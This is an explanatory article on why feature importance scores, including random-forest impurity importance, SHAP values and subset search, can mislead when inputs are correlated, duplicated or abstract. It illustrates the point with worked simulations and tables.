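# Why feature importance scores can fail when inputs are correlated or abstract: random-forest impurity importance, SHAP values and subset search

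## What feature importance scores measure

A feature importance score is a number that measures how much one input matters to a predictive model or to the task the model performs. Machine-learning researchers call these inputs features, while chemists and materials scientists call them descriptors. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) lists several uses for the scores, including ranking genes that may influence a disease, finding bugs in a model, and showing a bank customer how the lender's model treats an application. Software readily produces the scores, but they become hard to interpret when several inputs carry the same information or when the inputs have no plain meaning.

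### Trees, forests and three ways of scoring

A supervised model learns from examples whose outcomes are known. Each example is a row in a table. If the rows are houses, the features might be floor area, age and distance from a station, and the outcome the sale price. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the known outcomes, and the analyst then measures the error on rows held back from training. A decision tree is a supervised model made of successive splits. Houses above 100 square metres might go down one branch and the rest down another, and each branch splits again on whichever feature best separates high prices from low ones. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, often several hundred. Each tree trains on a random resample of the rows and chooses each split from a random subset of the features, so the trees make different errors and their average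 is usually more accurate than a single tree.

Impurity importance, used for random forests and other tree models, adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the spread of outcomes, or the mixing of classes, within the branches. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) works on any model. It divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, using a rule from game theory. Subset search retrains the model on different sets of features, adding or removing features step by step, and compares the errors. Permutation importance, often used as a comparison, measures how much the model's error rises when the analyst shuffles one feature's column.

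### Three questions behind one number

People use importance scores to answer at least three questions: which inputs the fitted model uses, which inputs carry information about the outcome, and which inputs would change the outcome if somebody altered them. Suppose a bakery trains a model to predict how long its dough takes to rise, using records that include the reading on a wall thermometer and the radiator setting. The thermometer reading carries information about the rising time whether or not the model uses it. Warming the thermometer by hand wouldn't change the rising time, but turning up the radiator would.

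*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes these questions precise by defining when the answer to each is "not at all". A model does not use a feature if changing that feature while holding the others fixed never changes the prediction. A feature carries no information if knowing its value does not change the probabilities of the outcomes, though this definition must specify whether the other features are already known. A feature has no causal effect if intervening to set it to any value leaves those probabilities unchanged.

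An input can easily affect the outcome without adding anything to a prediction of it. In one example, X determines M and M determines the outcome. Changing X changes the outcome, but X provides no further information about the outcome once M is known. In the bakery, the radiator sets the room temperature, which sets the rising time. If the table includes accurate temperature readings, the radiator setting is useless for predicting the rising time, even though the baker controls the temperature by adjusting the radiator.

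A model can also use features that carry no information about the outcome. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) simulated data with two almost identical features that had nothing to do with the outcome. Their linear model included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts nearly cancelled on real rows, so the term did no harm. Shuffling either feature alone broke the cancellation and raised the error, so permutation importance rated both as relevant. That rating is a fair description of the fitted formula, but neither feature is related to the outcome.

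People are most tempted to read importance scores causally, because they usually want to know what to do. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, warn in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* against using SHAP scores to decide which features to manipulate. Under some conditions, the questions do have the same answer. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, the feature is associated with the outcome exactly when it affects the outcome. They also prove that a sufficiently smooth function that gives the outcome exactly uses a feature exactly when that feature carries information about the outcome, provided the feature is free to vary given the other features, which is not the case for duplicated inputs.

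A local importance score describes one prediction, such as one batch of dough or one loan application, while a global score describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. SHAP values are local, but analysts often average their absolute values over many rows to get a global ranking. Impurity and permutation importance are global. A global score can be low for a feature that matters only in rare events. For example, a record of overnight power cuts could dominate the prediction for one cold morning and still score close to zero over the year. Averaged SHAP values still do not measure accuracy. Ewald and colleagues point out that they are calculated from the model's predictions without using the true outcomes, so a feature can have a large SHAP value because it pushes a prediction in the wrong direction.

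### Two thermometers in one room

Two features are correlated when their values tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. The correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely they follow a straight line. A feature is redundant when it adds no predictive information once certain other features are known. Correlated features need not be redundant, since each may contain information the other lacks, and one feature can be redundant given another without the reverse being true. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome equals X₁, and a second feature, X₂, is X₁ plus a little random noise. X₂ is redundant once X₁ is known, but X₁ still adds information when X₂ is known.

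Now suppose the bakery has a second thermometer that always agrees with the first, and that dough rises two minutes faster for every extra degree. A model can subtract 2 minutes per degree on the left thermometer and ignore the right one, or the reverse. It can also subtract 1 minute per degree on each, or subtract 5 for the left and add 3 for the right. All four models make identical predictions for every morning in the records, and will do so for any future morning when the thermometers agree. Yet the weight on the left thermometer is 2, 0, 1 or 5, depending on the model. The data fix only the sum of the two weights, so the question of which thermometer matters has no unique answer.

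Raskutti and colleagues work through two such models, one that puts all the weight on one copy and one that splits it evenly. They call the relevance of the individual features non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this sort could not determine it. The model with the even split does respond to each copy separately, returning 0 for readings of 0 and 0, and 1 for readings of 2 and 0. But in the second pair the thermometers disagree, which never happens in that room. Any method that probes a model with such inputs measures how the training procedure happened to set the model's output where there was no data.

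Features that nearly duplicate each other are common in practice. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann imagines a random forest that predicts heart attacks from several features, of which yesterday's body weight is the most important. If we add today's weight, some trees split on one weight and some on the other, which divides the importance between them. Another feature could then rank first, even though the relationship between weight and heart attacks hasn't changed.

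### First-in and last-in importance

One way out of the difficulty is to stop scoring features singly and start with sets. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the predictive power of a set S of features as

v(S) = (error of the best constant prediction) − (error of the best possible model that uses only the features in S).

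The empty set has a value of zero. With squared error, v(S) is the amount of the outcome's variance that the features in S can explain. In linear regression the usual choice is R², the explained share of the variance, as *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) notes. Researchers call any rule that assigns a worth to every set of features a value function. Covert and colleagues also define a version for one fitted model, which leaves the model unchanged and averages its predictions over the features outside S. This version measures what the fitted model gets out of its inputs, so it can differ from the best-possible-model version, which measures the information the features actually contain about the outcome, whenever the fitted model is imperfect.

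First-in importance, v({j}), is the gain from using feature j alone. Last-in importance, v(all) − v(all without j), is the gain from adding j to all the other features. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) calls these marginal and conditional importance. Analysts can estimate last-in importance by retraining the model without the feature, which is called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO).

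The table gives both scores for four pairs of features, with v as a share of the outcome's variance. In the first three rows, the pair could explain at most 80 percent of that variance. The noisy thermometers have independent errors, each with a tenth of the room temperature's variance.

| Pair of features | v of either alone | v of both | First-in, each | Last-in, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features with equal, additive effects | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
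| Two exact thermometers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Two noisy thermometers | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Two switches for one lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When features are unrelated and their effects are additive, the scores agree, so it doesn't matter which one "importance" refers to. When two thermometers are exact copies, their first-in scores add up to 1.60, twice the predictive power available, while their last-in scores add up to zero. An analyst who deleted every feature with a last-in score of zero would remove both thermometers and lose all the predictive power they provide. Small measurement errors change this only slightly. Each thermometer then helps average out the other's error, and its last-in score measures only that small gain.

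The reverse happens with a lamp controlled by a switch at each end of a staircase. You can't tell from the position of one switch whether the lamp is on, but you can from the positions of both. So a feature with a low first-in score can still be useful alongside others, just as one with a low last-in score can still be informative on its own.

Altmann simulated an outcome as the sum of four equally weighted features plus noise, then raised the correlation between the first two from 0 to 0.99. At 0.99, retraining a random forest without one of the pair hardly changed the error, because the remaining feature stood in for the missing one. Measured this way, the pair ranked below the other two features. Permutation importance moved the opposite way as the correlation rose and ranked the pair above them, probably because shuffling one of the pair creates combinations absent from the training data,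 for which the forest predicts poorly.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend first-in importance for screening, or for judging whether a cheap measurement could replace a fuller set, and last-in importance for deciding whether one more measurement is worth collecting. A doctor with a panel of blood tests may want both scores. A test with a high first-in score and a last-in score of zero is a good substitute for the others, but isn't worth paying for in addition to them. The Shapley rule behind SHAP averages a feature's gain over every stage from first in to last in.

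### Abstract features

All of this assumes that somebody who learns which feature matters will know how to use that information. The assumption can fail when a feature is abstract, meaning that a person cannot readily translate its value into a property they understand or could change. Materials scientists, for instance, often describe an atom's surroundings with a method called smooth overlap of atomic positions, or SOAP. It replaces each neighbouring atom with a small blur, writes the resulting cloud as a sum of standard mathematical shapes, and computes the features from the amounts of each shape. Owens, Mathew and colleagues (2024) remark in *Describe, Transform, Machine Learning* that such descriptors are often "far removed from the intuitive, three-dimensional space" that atoms occupy. If the 143rd feature ranks highest in importance, a metallurgist still does not know which atoms to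 look at.

A simpler model does not cure this. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, gave child-welfare screeners explanations of a linear model, about the most transparent kind there is, built on more than 400 features. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features themselves. People had chosen those features by hand and worded them in ordinary language, so they were far less abstract than a SOAP coordinate, and they still caused trouble. (Zytek and colleagues use "abstract" for something helpful, a summary such as a student's "participation"; the sense here is nearly the opposite.)

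Correlation and abstractness are separate problems. The two thermometers' readings are easy to understand but completely redundant. Principal components, a standard way of recombining a table's columns, are uncorrelated by construction, yet each one may mix all the original measurements and mean nothing to the person who took them. The two problems often occur together in scientific data, because a single arrangement of atoms determines all the coordinates of an expansion, so moving one atom changes many of them at once.

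## A regression in which noise outranks the true causes

Impurity importance takes almost no computation beyond training the random forest, and analysts often use it to rank and select features. It works well when the features are unrelated, but when they are correlated, it can rank features that have no effect on the outcome above the ones that produce it. This happens in a simulated regression with only five features.

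### From splits to a score

When the outcome Y is a number, the best split is the one that most reduces the variance of Y within the branches. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, writes the gain from splitting a group of rows A on feature j at threshold z as

gain(A, j, z) = Var(Y in A) − (share of A's rows on the left) × Var(Y on the left) − (share on the right) × Var(Y on the right).

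The impurity importance of feature j in one tree is

importance(j) = the sum, over every group A that the tree splits on j, of (share of all rows that are in A) × (gain from splitting A).

A forest's score for a feature is the average of the scores from its trees. In classification, the Gini index usually replaces the variance. It is the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the share of the group's rows in a class, so it is zero when the group contains only one class.

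Suppose four batches of dough took 50, 54, 70 and 74 minutes to rise. The variance is 104. A split on room temperature separates the two quick batches from the two slow ones and leaves a variance of 4 on each side, a gain of 100. A second split, on flour type, separates the 50 from the 54. Its gain is 4, but it involves only half the batches, so flour scores 2. The tree doesn't split the slow batches, which leaves an average squared error of 2 over all four batches. The scores and the error add up to 104. Scornet proves that this sum always equals the variance of the outcome.

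Impurity importance divides the explained variance among the features. This division can mislead because each split's whole gain goes to one feature, even if another feature would have separated nearly the same rows.

### Five features, two causes

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulate 1,000 rows with five features and the outcome

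Y = X₁ + X₂ + ε,

where ε is random error. The features and the error all follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ and X₂ are the true causes. X₃, X₄ and X₅ do not appear in the formula, and Fröhlich and colleagues call them noise features. The forest considers two randomly chosen features at each split. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each of three patterns of correlation and averaged the scores.

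The two causes scored highest when all the features were independent, and also when every pair had a correlation of 0.8. The third pattern lowered only the correlation between X₁ and X₂, from 0.8 to 0.5, and the three noise features then scored higher than either cause.

The noise features outrank the causes because they have a higher covariance with Y. A noise feature has a covariance of 0.8 with each cause, so its covariance with their sum is 1.6. A cause has a covariance of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other cause, for a total of 1.5. For normally distributed features with variance 1, the best first split on a feature is at its mean, and the gain is 2/π times the squared covariance with Y.

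| Correlation of X₁ and X₂ | Correlation of every other pair | Covariance with Y: cause | Covariance with Y: noise feature | First-split gain: cause | First-split gain: noise feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.06 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.43 | 1.63 |

The order reverses when the correlation between the causes falls below 0.6. If two of the five features are drawn at random, at least one is noise 90% of the time, so in the third pattern about 90% of the trees begin with a split on noise.

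The true causes remain at a disadvantage further down the tree. If the early splits have determined X₃ exactly, another noise feature would explain a further 0.28 of the outcome's total variance of 4, while X₁ would explain only 0.13. In the few trees that determine X₁ first, the best next feature would be X₂, which would explain another 0.75.

The name "noise" is slightly misleading, because these three features contain a great deal of information about Y. Together they can explain 74 percent of its variance, against 75 percent for the two causes. Alone, each noise feature explains 64 percent (its first-in importance), against 56 percent for each cause. The forest's ranking is therefore a fair guide to which single feature best predicts Y, but a wrong one to which features produce it.

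Last-in importance does rank the causes first. But it is only about 0.01 for a cause, compared with zero for a noise feature, so an analyst who retrained the model without X₁ would hardly notice the difference. This matters in genomic fine-mapping, the application that inspired the work, where geneticists search among neighbouring, correlated DNA variants for the few that have an effect.

### What the theory guarantees

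Scornet shows that impurity importance has a clear meaning when the features are independent of each other and the outcome is additive, meaning that it is the sum of a separate contribution from each feature, plus random error. If the trees are deep but not fully grown, each feature's score then converges to the variance of its contribution as the amount of data grows.

A linear model shows how the splits add up to that figure. Let feature j be uniform between 0 and 1, with coefficient α. The first split on it cuts its range in half and removes α²/16 of the variance. Splitting both halves again removes a quarter as much, the next round a quarter of that, and so on. The total is α²/12, the variance of the feature's contribution. A feature with twice the coefficient gets four times the score, and every tree gives the same scores in the limit.

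If the features' contributions multiply instead of adding, their importance scores depend on the order of the splits. Scornet analyzes an outcome proportional to the product of two features that play identical roles. After two levels of splits, the feature that the tree split on second has the higher score, by a ratio of 5 to 4.

Dependence between the features distorts the importance scores more. In Scornet's example the outcome is Y = X₁ + X₂ + αX₃ + ε, where X₃ is independent of X₁ and X₂. The pair (X₁, X₂) falls at random within 2^β equal squares placed corner to corner along the diagonal of the unit square. When β = 0 there is one square, and X₁ and X₂ are independent. When β = 1 there are two, so X₁ is below ½ exactly when X₂ is. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 1 − 1/4^β, which rises with β.

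X₃ still gets the variance of its own contribution. For X₁ and X₂, the theorem fixes only the sum of their scores, which converges to the variance of X₁ + X₂, or 1/3 − (1/6)(1/4)^β. The case of two squares shows why the individual scores are not determined. Splitting X₁ at ½ separates exactly the same rows as splitting X₂ at ½, and either split lowers the variance by the same amount, 1/4. The training rule has no basis for choosing between them, but only the variable that is split gets credit for the reduction.

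With more squares, such ties occur in β successive rounds of splits. One tree can split on X₁ at every tie, and another can split on X₂. Both trees are consistent with the training rule and can make identical predictions, but their scores for X₁ differ by 1/3 − (1/3)(1/4)^β.

| β | Correlation of X₁ and X₂ | Sum of their scores | Score of X₁ if every tie goes to X₁ | Score of X₁ if every tie goes to X₂ |
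|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.271 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.323 | 0.318 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0001 |

At a correlation of 0.75, the choice of tree already moves most of the pair's importance from one feature to the other. (The theorem covers β from 0 to 5, because part of the proof relies on numerical checks for those values.)

Scornet's example also shows that trees favor splitting on positively correlated inputs. X₁ and X₂ have coefficients of 1, but once they are correlated, the tree splits first on X₃ only if its coefficient is above 2. Negative correlation would have the opposite effect.

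Averaging over many trees helps with the ties. X₁ and X₂ have symmetric roles, so random choices should favour each about equally often. Scornet recommends averaging over many shallow trees for this reason. *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* likewise treats the stability of the scores as a reason to choose the number of trees carefully (2026). But averaging cannot correct the scores in the five-feature regression, because the gains favour the noise features in every tree. Adding trees only makes the estimate of the biased score more precise.

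### Masking

A feature can also be passed over for splits because a competitor's gain is just slightly larger, which is called masking. *Understanding Random Forests* (Louppe, 2014) gives an example in which X₁ determines the outcome completely and X₂ is a slightly noisy copy of it. If every split can use either feature, all the trees split on X₁ first. This leaves nothing for X₂ to explain, so X₂ scores zero although it is almost as informative.

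Leo Breiman and colleagues, who developed the standard tree-growing procedure in 1984, dealt with this through surrogate splits. For each split in the tree, they found the split on each other feature that best imitated it, and credited that feature with the surrogate's gain. Random forests instead consider only K randomly chosen features at each split, so X₂ can be used when the draw leaves out X₁. X₂ may also happen to give a better split than X₁ in some of the resampled training sets.

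With K = 1, X₂ comes first in half of the trees, and the two features get nearly equal scores. With K = 2 and no other features in the table, X₁ completely masks X₂, which scores zero. Adding a useless third feature made of random numbers, with K still at 2, raises the score of X₂ to about a third of the total, because one draw in three leaves out X₁ and X₂ therefore takes the first split in a third of the trees.

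Louppe also derives what the score measures when K = 1 and each feature has a limited number of categories. The trees in this analysis split on every category of the drawn feature and keep splitting until they have used all the features. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) points out that, with unlimited data, a feature's score then follows the Shapley rule, which averages what the feature adds to each set of features that the tree could have used before it. A feature scores zero only if it adds nothing to any of these sets. With a larger K, a feature that adds something even when all the others are known still scores above zero, but a redundant one can score zero.

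However, setting K to 1 would not put the causes first in the five-feature regression. If we apply the same average to the variance that the best possible model could explain, each noise feature gets 0.62 and each cause gets 0.57, out of a total of 3. The noise features explain less than the causes when added last, but their advantage when added first outweighs that. A small K can also make the forest less accurate. On a simulated problem with ten features, Louppe found that K = 1 gave poor predictions and the error was lowest at K = 5.

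Two other distortions can occur even without correlation. The first is a bias towards continuous features and others with many distinct values. Each extra value adds a possible split, and one of those splits may reduce the variance by luck. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, give this bias as one reason for avoiding the Gini score.

The second distortion comes from fully grown trees, which keep splitting until each final group contains a single row. Their training error is zero, so the scores add up to the whole variance of the outcome, including random error. In the third version of the five-feature regression, the scores would total about 4, although the features can explain only 3. The extra unit goes to whichever features the tree used to fit the error. Scornet warns against ever taking impurity importance from fully grown trees,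 even though forests commonly use them.

### Reweighting the rows before each split

Fröhlich and colleagues repair the five-feature problem by changing how the forest chooses its splits. Their method, local sample weighting, gives some rows more weight than others, so that the feature under consideration is no longer correlated with the rest. The idea comes from causal inference. If older patients are more likely to receive a drug, epidemiologists can give extra weight to young patients who took it and old patients who did not, until age and treatment are unrelated in the weighted data. For feature j, a row's weight is

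weight = P(X_j takes the row's value) ÷ P(X_j takes the row's value, given the row's other features).

Rows with unusual combinations of values get large weights. In one of their examples, two features, X₁ and X₂, are each 0 or 1 and agree in 80 percent of rows, and the outcome equals X₁. The average outcome is 0.2 when X₂ = 0 and 0.8 when X₂ = 1, so a split on X₂ looks useful. The formula gives a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 to rows where the features agree and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 to rows where they disagree. All four combinations then count equally, so the average outcome becomes 0.5 whatever the value of X₂. Splitting on X₂ no longer gains anything, while splitting on X₁ still explains all the variation in the outcome.

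Weighting can also reveal a cause hidden by correlation. In another example with the same two features, changing X₁ from 0 to 1 raises the outcome by 5, and the same change in X₂ lowers it by 3. Because the features usually have the same value, the unweighted average outcome is 1 for both values of X₂. After weighting, the averages are 2.5 and −0.5, which differ by the true effect of −3.

The forest recomputes the weights at every split, separately for each feature it considers. This is easier than finding one set of weights that makes all the features independent at once. The method has to estimate the probabilities in the formula. In their simulations, Fröhlich and colleagues used linear regression to predict each continuous feature from the others, and logistic regression for the discrete features.

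The main drawback is that uneven weights waste data. A standard formula for the effective number of rows is (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights). In the first example with two features, weighting reduces 100 rows to an effective 64. Stronger correlation makes the unusual rows rarer and their weights larger, until a handful of rows determine the split.

A setting called η therefore specifies the smallest acceptable effective sample size, as a fraction of the actual sample size. If the weights would push the effective sample size below this minimum, the method caps the largest weights and spreads the excess over the other rows. With η = 1 all rows count equally, and lower values allow the weights to remove more of the correlation. Fröhlich and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between interpretation and prediction. When they varied η from 0.01 to 0.80 in a ten-feature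 simulation, lower values separated causes from noise much better but made predictions slightly worse.

Their main simulations used seven formulas, 10 to 100 features and 500 or 5,000 rows, with 250 datasets for each combination and η set to 0.25. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the importance ranking separated causes from noise. This area equals 1 when every cause ranks above every noise feature. In the hardest cases, X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and each had a correlation of 0.8 with a noise feature, X₃. The table gives the results for Y = X₁ + X₂ plus a small random error, with 100 features. Each cell shows the ordinary forest's score first and the reweighted forest's score second.

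| Data | Separation of causes from noise | R² on similar test data | R² on test data with independent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, 500 rows | 0.417 → 0.547 | 0.849 → 0.845 | 0.315 → 0.516 |
| Continuous, 5,000 rows | 0.417 → 0.656 | 0.885 → 0.888 | 0.445 → 0.668 |
| Discrete, 500 rows | 0.417 → 0.417 | 0.885 → 0.886 | 0.265 → 0.358 |
| Discrete, 5,000 rows | 0.417 → 0.999 | 0.898 → 0.902 | 0.600 → 0.787 |

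The measure repeatedly equals 0.417 because it takes that value when a noise feature ranks first and the two causes rank second and third. The ordinary forest almost always ranked them this way, and ten times as much data did not help. Reweighting corrected the ranking for discrete features, but only with 5,000 rows, and partly corrected it for continuous ones.

When the test data resembled the training data, reweighting barely affected accuracy, changing R² by at most 0.018 across all the simulations. The ordinary forest did much worse when the test features were independent, because it had relied on X₃ as a stand-in for X₁ and X₂. Both forests ranked the features almost perfectly when there was only one cause or when the causes belonged to separate groups of correlated features.

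These conditions favour the method, since all the data are simulated and linear regression is a natural way to predict one normally distributed feature from others. To save time, the method adjusts only for a short list of features, up to ten in the simulations, taken from the impurity ranking of an ordinary forest. If a cause ranks too low to be included, the weights will not account for it. Training still takes longer, by a factor that grows roughly with the list's length.

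The method also needs rows in which the correlated features disagree. In the third version of the five-feature regression, the other four features predict 96 percent of the variance of X₁, so only a few rows help isolate its effect. Two thermometers that always agree provide no such rows. Fröhlich and colleagues define a cause as a feature that can change the expected outcome when it alone changes, within the range of inputs that can occur. By that definition, neither thermometer is a cause, because neither reading can change without the other.

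### Other corrected scores

Most other corrections to impurity importance address different problems. Scornet mentions a version by Zhengze Zhou and Giles Hooker that computes the gains on separate test rows, which reduces the inflation from overfitting. Xiao Li and colleagues showed that the inflation for irrelevant features tends to be larger in deep trees, and proposed a debiased score. Neither correction is likely to reverse the ranking in the five-feature regression, because the noise features predict Y on new rows too. A forest by Tao Zhang and colleagues is closer to local sample weighting, since it chooses splits by each feature's estimated causal effect. Fröhlich and colleagues note that this forest works only for outcomes with two classes.

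Zhou, Xu and colleagues correct the forest's accuracy-based score instead of the impurity score. For each feature, they remove the other features that are correlated with it among rows with the same outcome. They then train one forest with the feature and one without, and take the difference in accuracy as its importance. They tested this on seven measurements of wheat kernels from three varieties. One measurement, compactness, is calculated from area and perimeter and had an uncorrected score close to zero. The correction raised its score slightly and raised the scores of area, perimeter and groove length substantially.

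This counteracts masking, but it moves the score towards first-in importance, which favours the noise features. In the five-feature regression, each noise feature has a correlation of at least 0.44 with each of the other four features after controlling for Y. With a cut-off below 0.44, and explained variance in place of accuracy, the method would score each noise feature on its own and give it 0.64, while a cause would get at most 0.56.

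## A duplicated column and its SHAP values

Impurity importance credits each split to a single feature, whereas SHAP divides a prediction among the features by a rule that gives interchangeable features equal shares. This rule alone doesn't solve the problem of duplicated columns, because it doesn't specify what to feed the model in place of a feature the analyst withholds. When features are correlated, that choice can greatly change the scores.

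### The Shapley rule

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how the members of a team might fairly divide what they earn together. SHAP treats the features as the team and the gap between one prediction and the average prediction as the earnings. Let v(S) be the worth of a set S of features, and let M be the number of features. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, give the share of feature j as

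score(j) = the sum, over every set S without j, of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of features in S, and n! is the number of ways to put n things in order. In other words, add the features one at a time, credit each with the change in v when it joins, and average the credits over every possible order. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features there are only two orders, so

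score(1) = ½ × [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

This is the average of the feature's first-in and last-in gains. With more features, each position in the order has the same weight, 1/M.

Shapley proved that only his rule satisfies four axioms. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) sets them out. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the whole amount, v(all) − v(∅). Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every set. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set. Additivity requires the scores for a sum of two games to be the sums of the separate scores, so an analyst can score each tree in a forest and average the results. Biccari and colleagues prove that for a model with several outputs, the only way to satisfy the axioms is to apply the rule to each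 output separately.

The axioms determine how to divide the total for a given v, but they leave the choice of v open. Two analysts who choose different v can both satisfy the axioms and still get different scores for the same prediction.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

For a single prediction, v(S) is the output to expect from the model when only the features in S are available. The model still needs a number for every input, so the analyst has to fill in the rest. The marginal value function takes the missing values from randomly chosen rows, without regard to the known ones:

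v(S) = the average of f(known values of S, values of the other features from a random row).

The conditional value function uses only values that are likely given the known ones:

v(S) = the average of f over rows in which the features in S have their known values.

Many papers call the first version interventional and the second observational. ("Marginal" here does not refer to first-in importance.) The two versions give the same SHAP values when the features are independent.

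Suppose a model returns its first input, so f(x) = x₁. The table also has a second column, x₂, that the model doesn't use. Both features follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The row to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 2. The prediction for this row is 2, and the average prediction is 0.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither feature known | 0 | 0 |
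| v with x₁ known | 2 | 2 |
| v with x₂ known | 0 | 1.8 |
| v with both known | 2 | 2 |
| **Score of x₁** | **2** | **1.1** |
| **Score of x₂** | **0** | **0.9** |

The two versions of v differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal version fills in x₁ from random rows, where its average is 0. The conditional version accounts for x₁ probably being high when x₂ is high, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. So x₂ is a dummy only under the marginal version, and the same axioms give it 0 there and almost half the prediction under the conditional version.

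Conditional scores can look odd even when the model returns exactly its average output. For example, when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, the output is average, but the scores are −0.9 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂. Learning x₂ first raises the expected output to 1.8, and then learning x₁ brings it back to the average.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use can be helpful, for instance to someone checking whether a lender's model relies on a stand-in for race. Others consider this a paradox, and researchers still disagree about which version of SHAP values to use.

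Both versions are called SHAP. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP values in 2017 using conditional averages, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, estimates those averages by assuming that the features are independent. It therefore approximates the marginal version, as Kumar and colleagues note. The popular shap package also mainly estimates marginal values, while the shapr package estimates conditional ones, according to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026).

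### Three models that agree on every row

Now let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁, like the bakery's second thermometer. The models x₁, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 10x₁ − 9x₂ then make identical predictions on every row. These are the scores at x₁ = x₂ = 2, again with means of 0.

| Model | Marginal scores of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
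| 10x₁ − 9x₂ | 20 and −18 | 1 and 1 |

In a linear model, the marginal score of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and the mean. The third model gives x₁ a score of 20 because the calculation sets x₁ to 2 while x₂ averages 0, and 10 × 2 − 9 × 0 = 20. No row in the data has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. The scores satisfy the efficiency axiom, since 20 − 18 = 2, but a reader would conclude that two strong effects are pulling the prediction in opposite directions, when nothing in the data corresponds to either effect.

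The cancelling scores can also push a useful feature down a global ranking. Suppose the first and third models each gain an independent third feature with a weight of 5, becoming x₁ + 5x₃ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ + 5x₃. Averaged over many rows, the absolute scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.8, 0 and 4 in the first model, and 8, 7.2 and 4 in the third. x₃ falls from first place to last, even though it accounts for nearly all the variation in the predictions.

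Many training methods avoid such extreme weights. Ridge regression, for example, penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so it would split the weight evenly and the marginal scores would be 1 and 1. These scores reflect the penalty rather than the data, even though they look sensible.

Conditional scores are the same for all three because they depend only on predictions for inputs that can occur. Knowing either copy determines the other, so v is 2 whether the analyst knows x₁, x₂ or both, and by symmetry each copy gets half the credit. This split has an unwelcome effect on the other features in the table, even though it seems fair to the duplicates.

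### Listing a copy can reverse a ranking

Kumar and colleagues consider two features, A and B, and then add C, an exact copy of B. Write v(AB) for the conditional worth of A and B together, and let v be zero for the empty set. Without C, the Shapley rule gives

score(A) = ½ v(A) + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)]

score(B) = ½ v(B) + ½ [v(AB) − v(A)].

Since B and C always have the same value, knowing both is no better than knowing one. So v(B) = v(C) = v(BC), and v(AB) = v(AC) = v(ABC). Putting these into the formula for three features gives

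score(A) = ⅓ v(A) + ⅔ [v(AB) − v(B)]

score(B) = score(C) = ⅓ v(B) + ⅙ [v(AB) − v(A)].

Suppose v(A) = 5, v(B) = 6 and v(AB) = 8. With two features, A scores 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 and B scores 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. Three features can be added in six orders, and each feature's score is its average credit over those orders.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 3 | 0 |
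| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| **Average** | **3** | **2.5** | **2.5** |

Adding C moves A above B in the ranking, even though the model's predictions and the information in the table haven't changed. B's score falls because B adds nothing when C is added before it. A's score falls too, because A is now added first in only a third of the orders instead of half, and it adds less once B or C is present. With nine identical columns in place of B and C, A's score would fall to 2.3, close to its last-in gain of 2, and each of the nine would score about 0.63.

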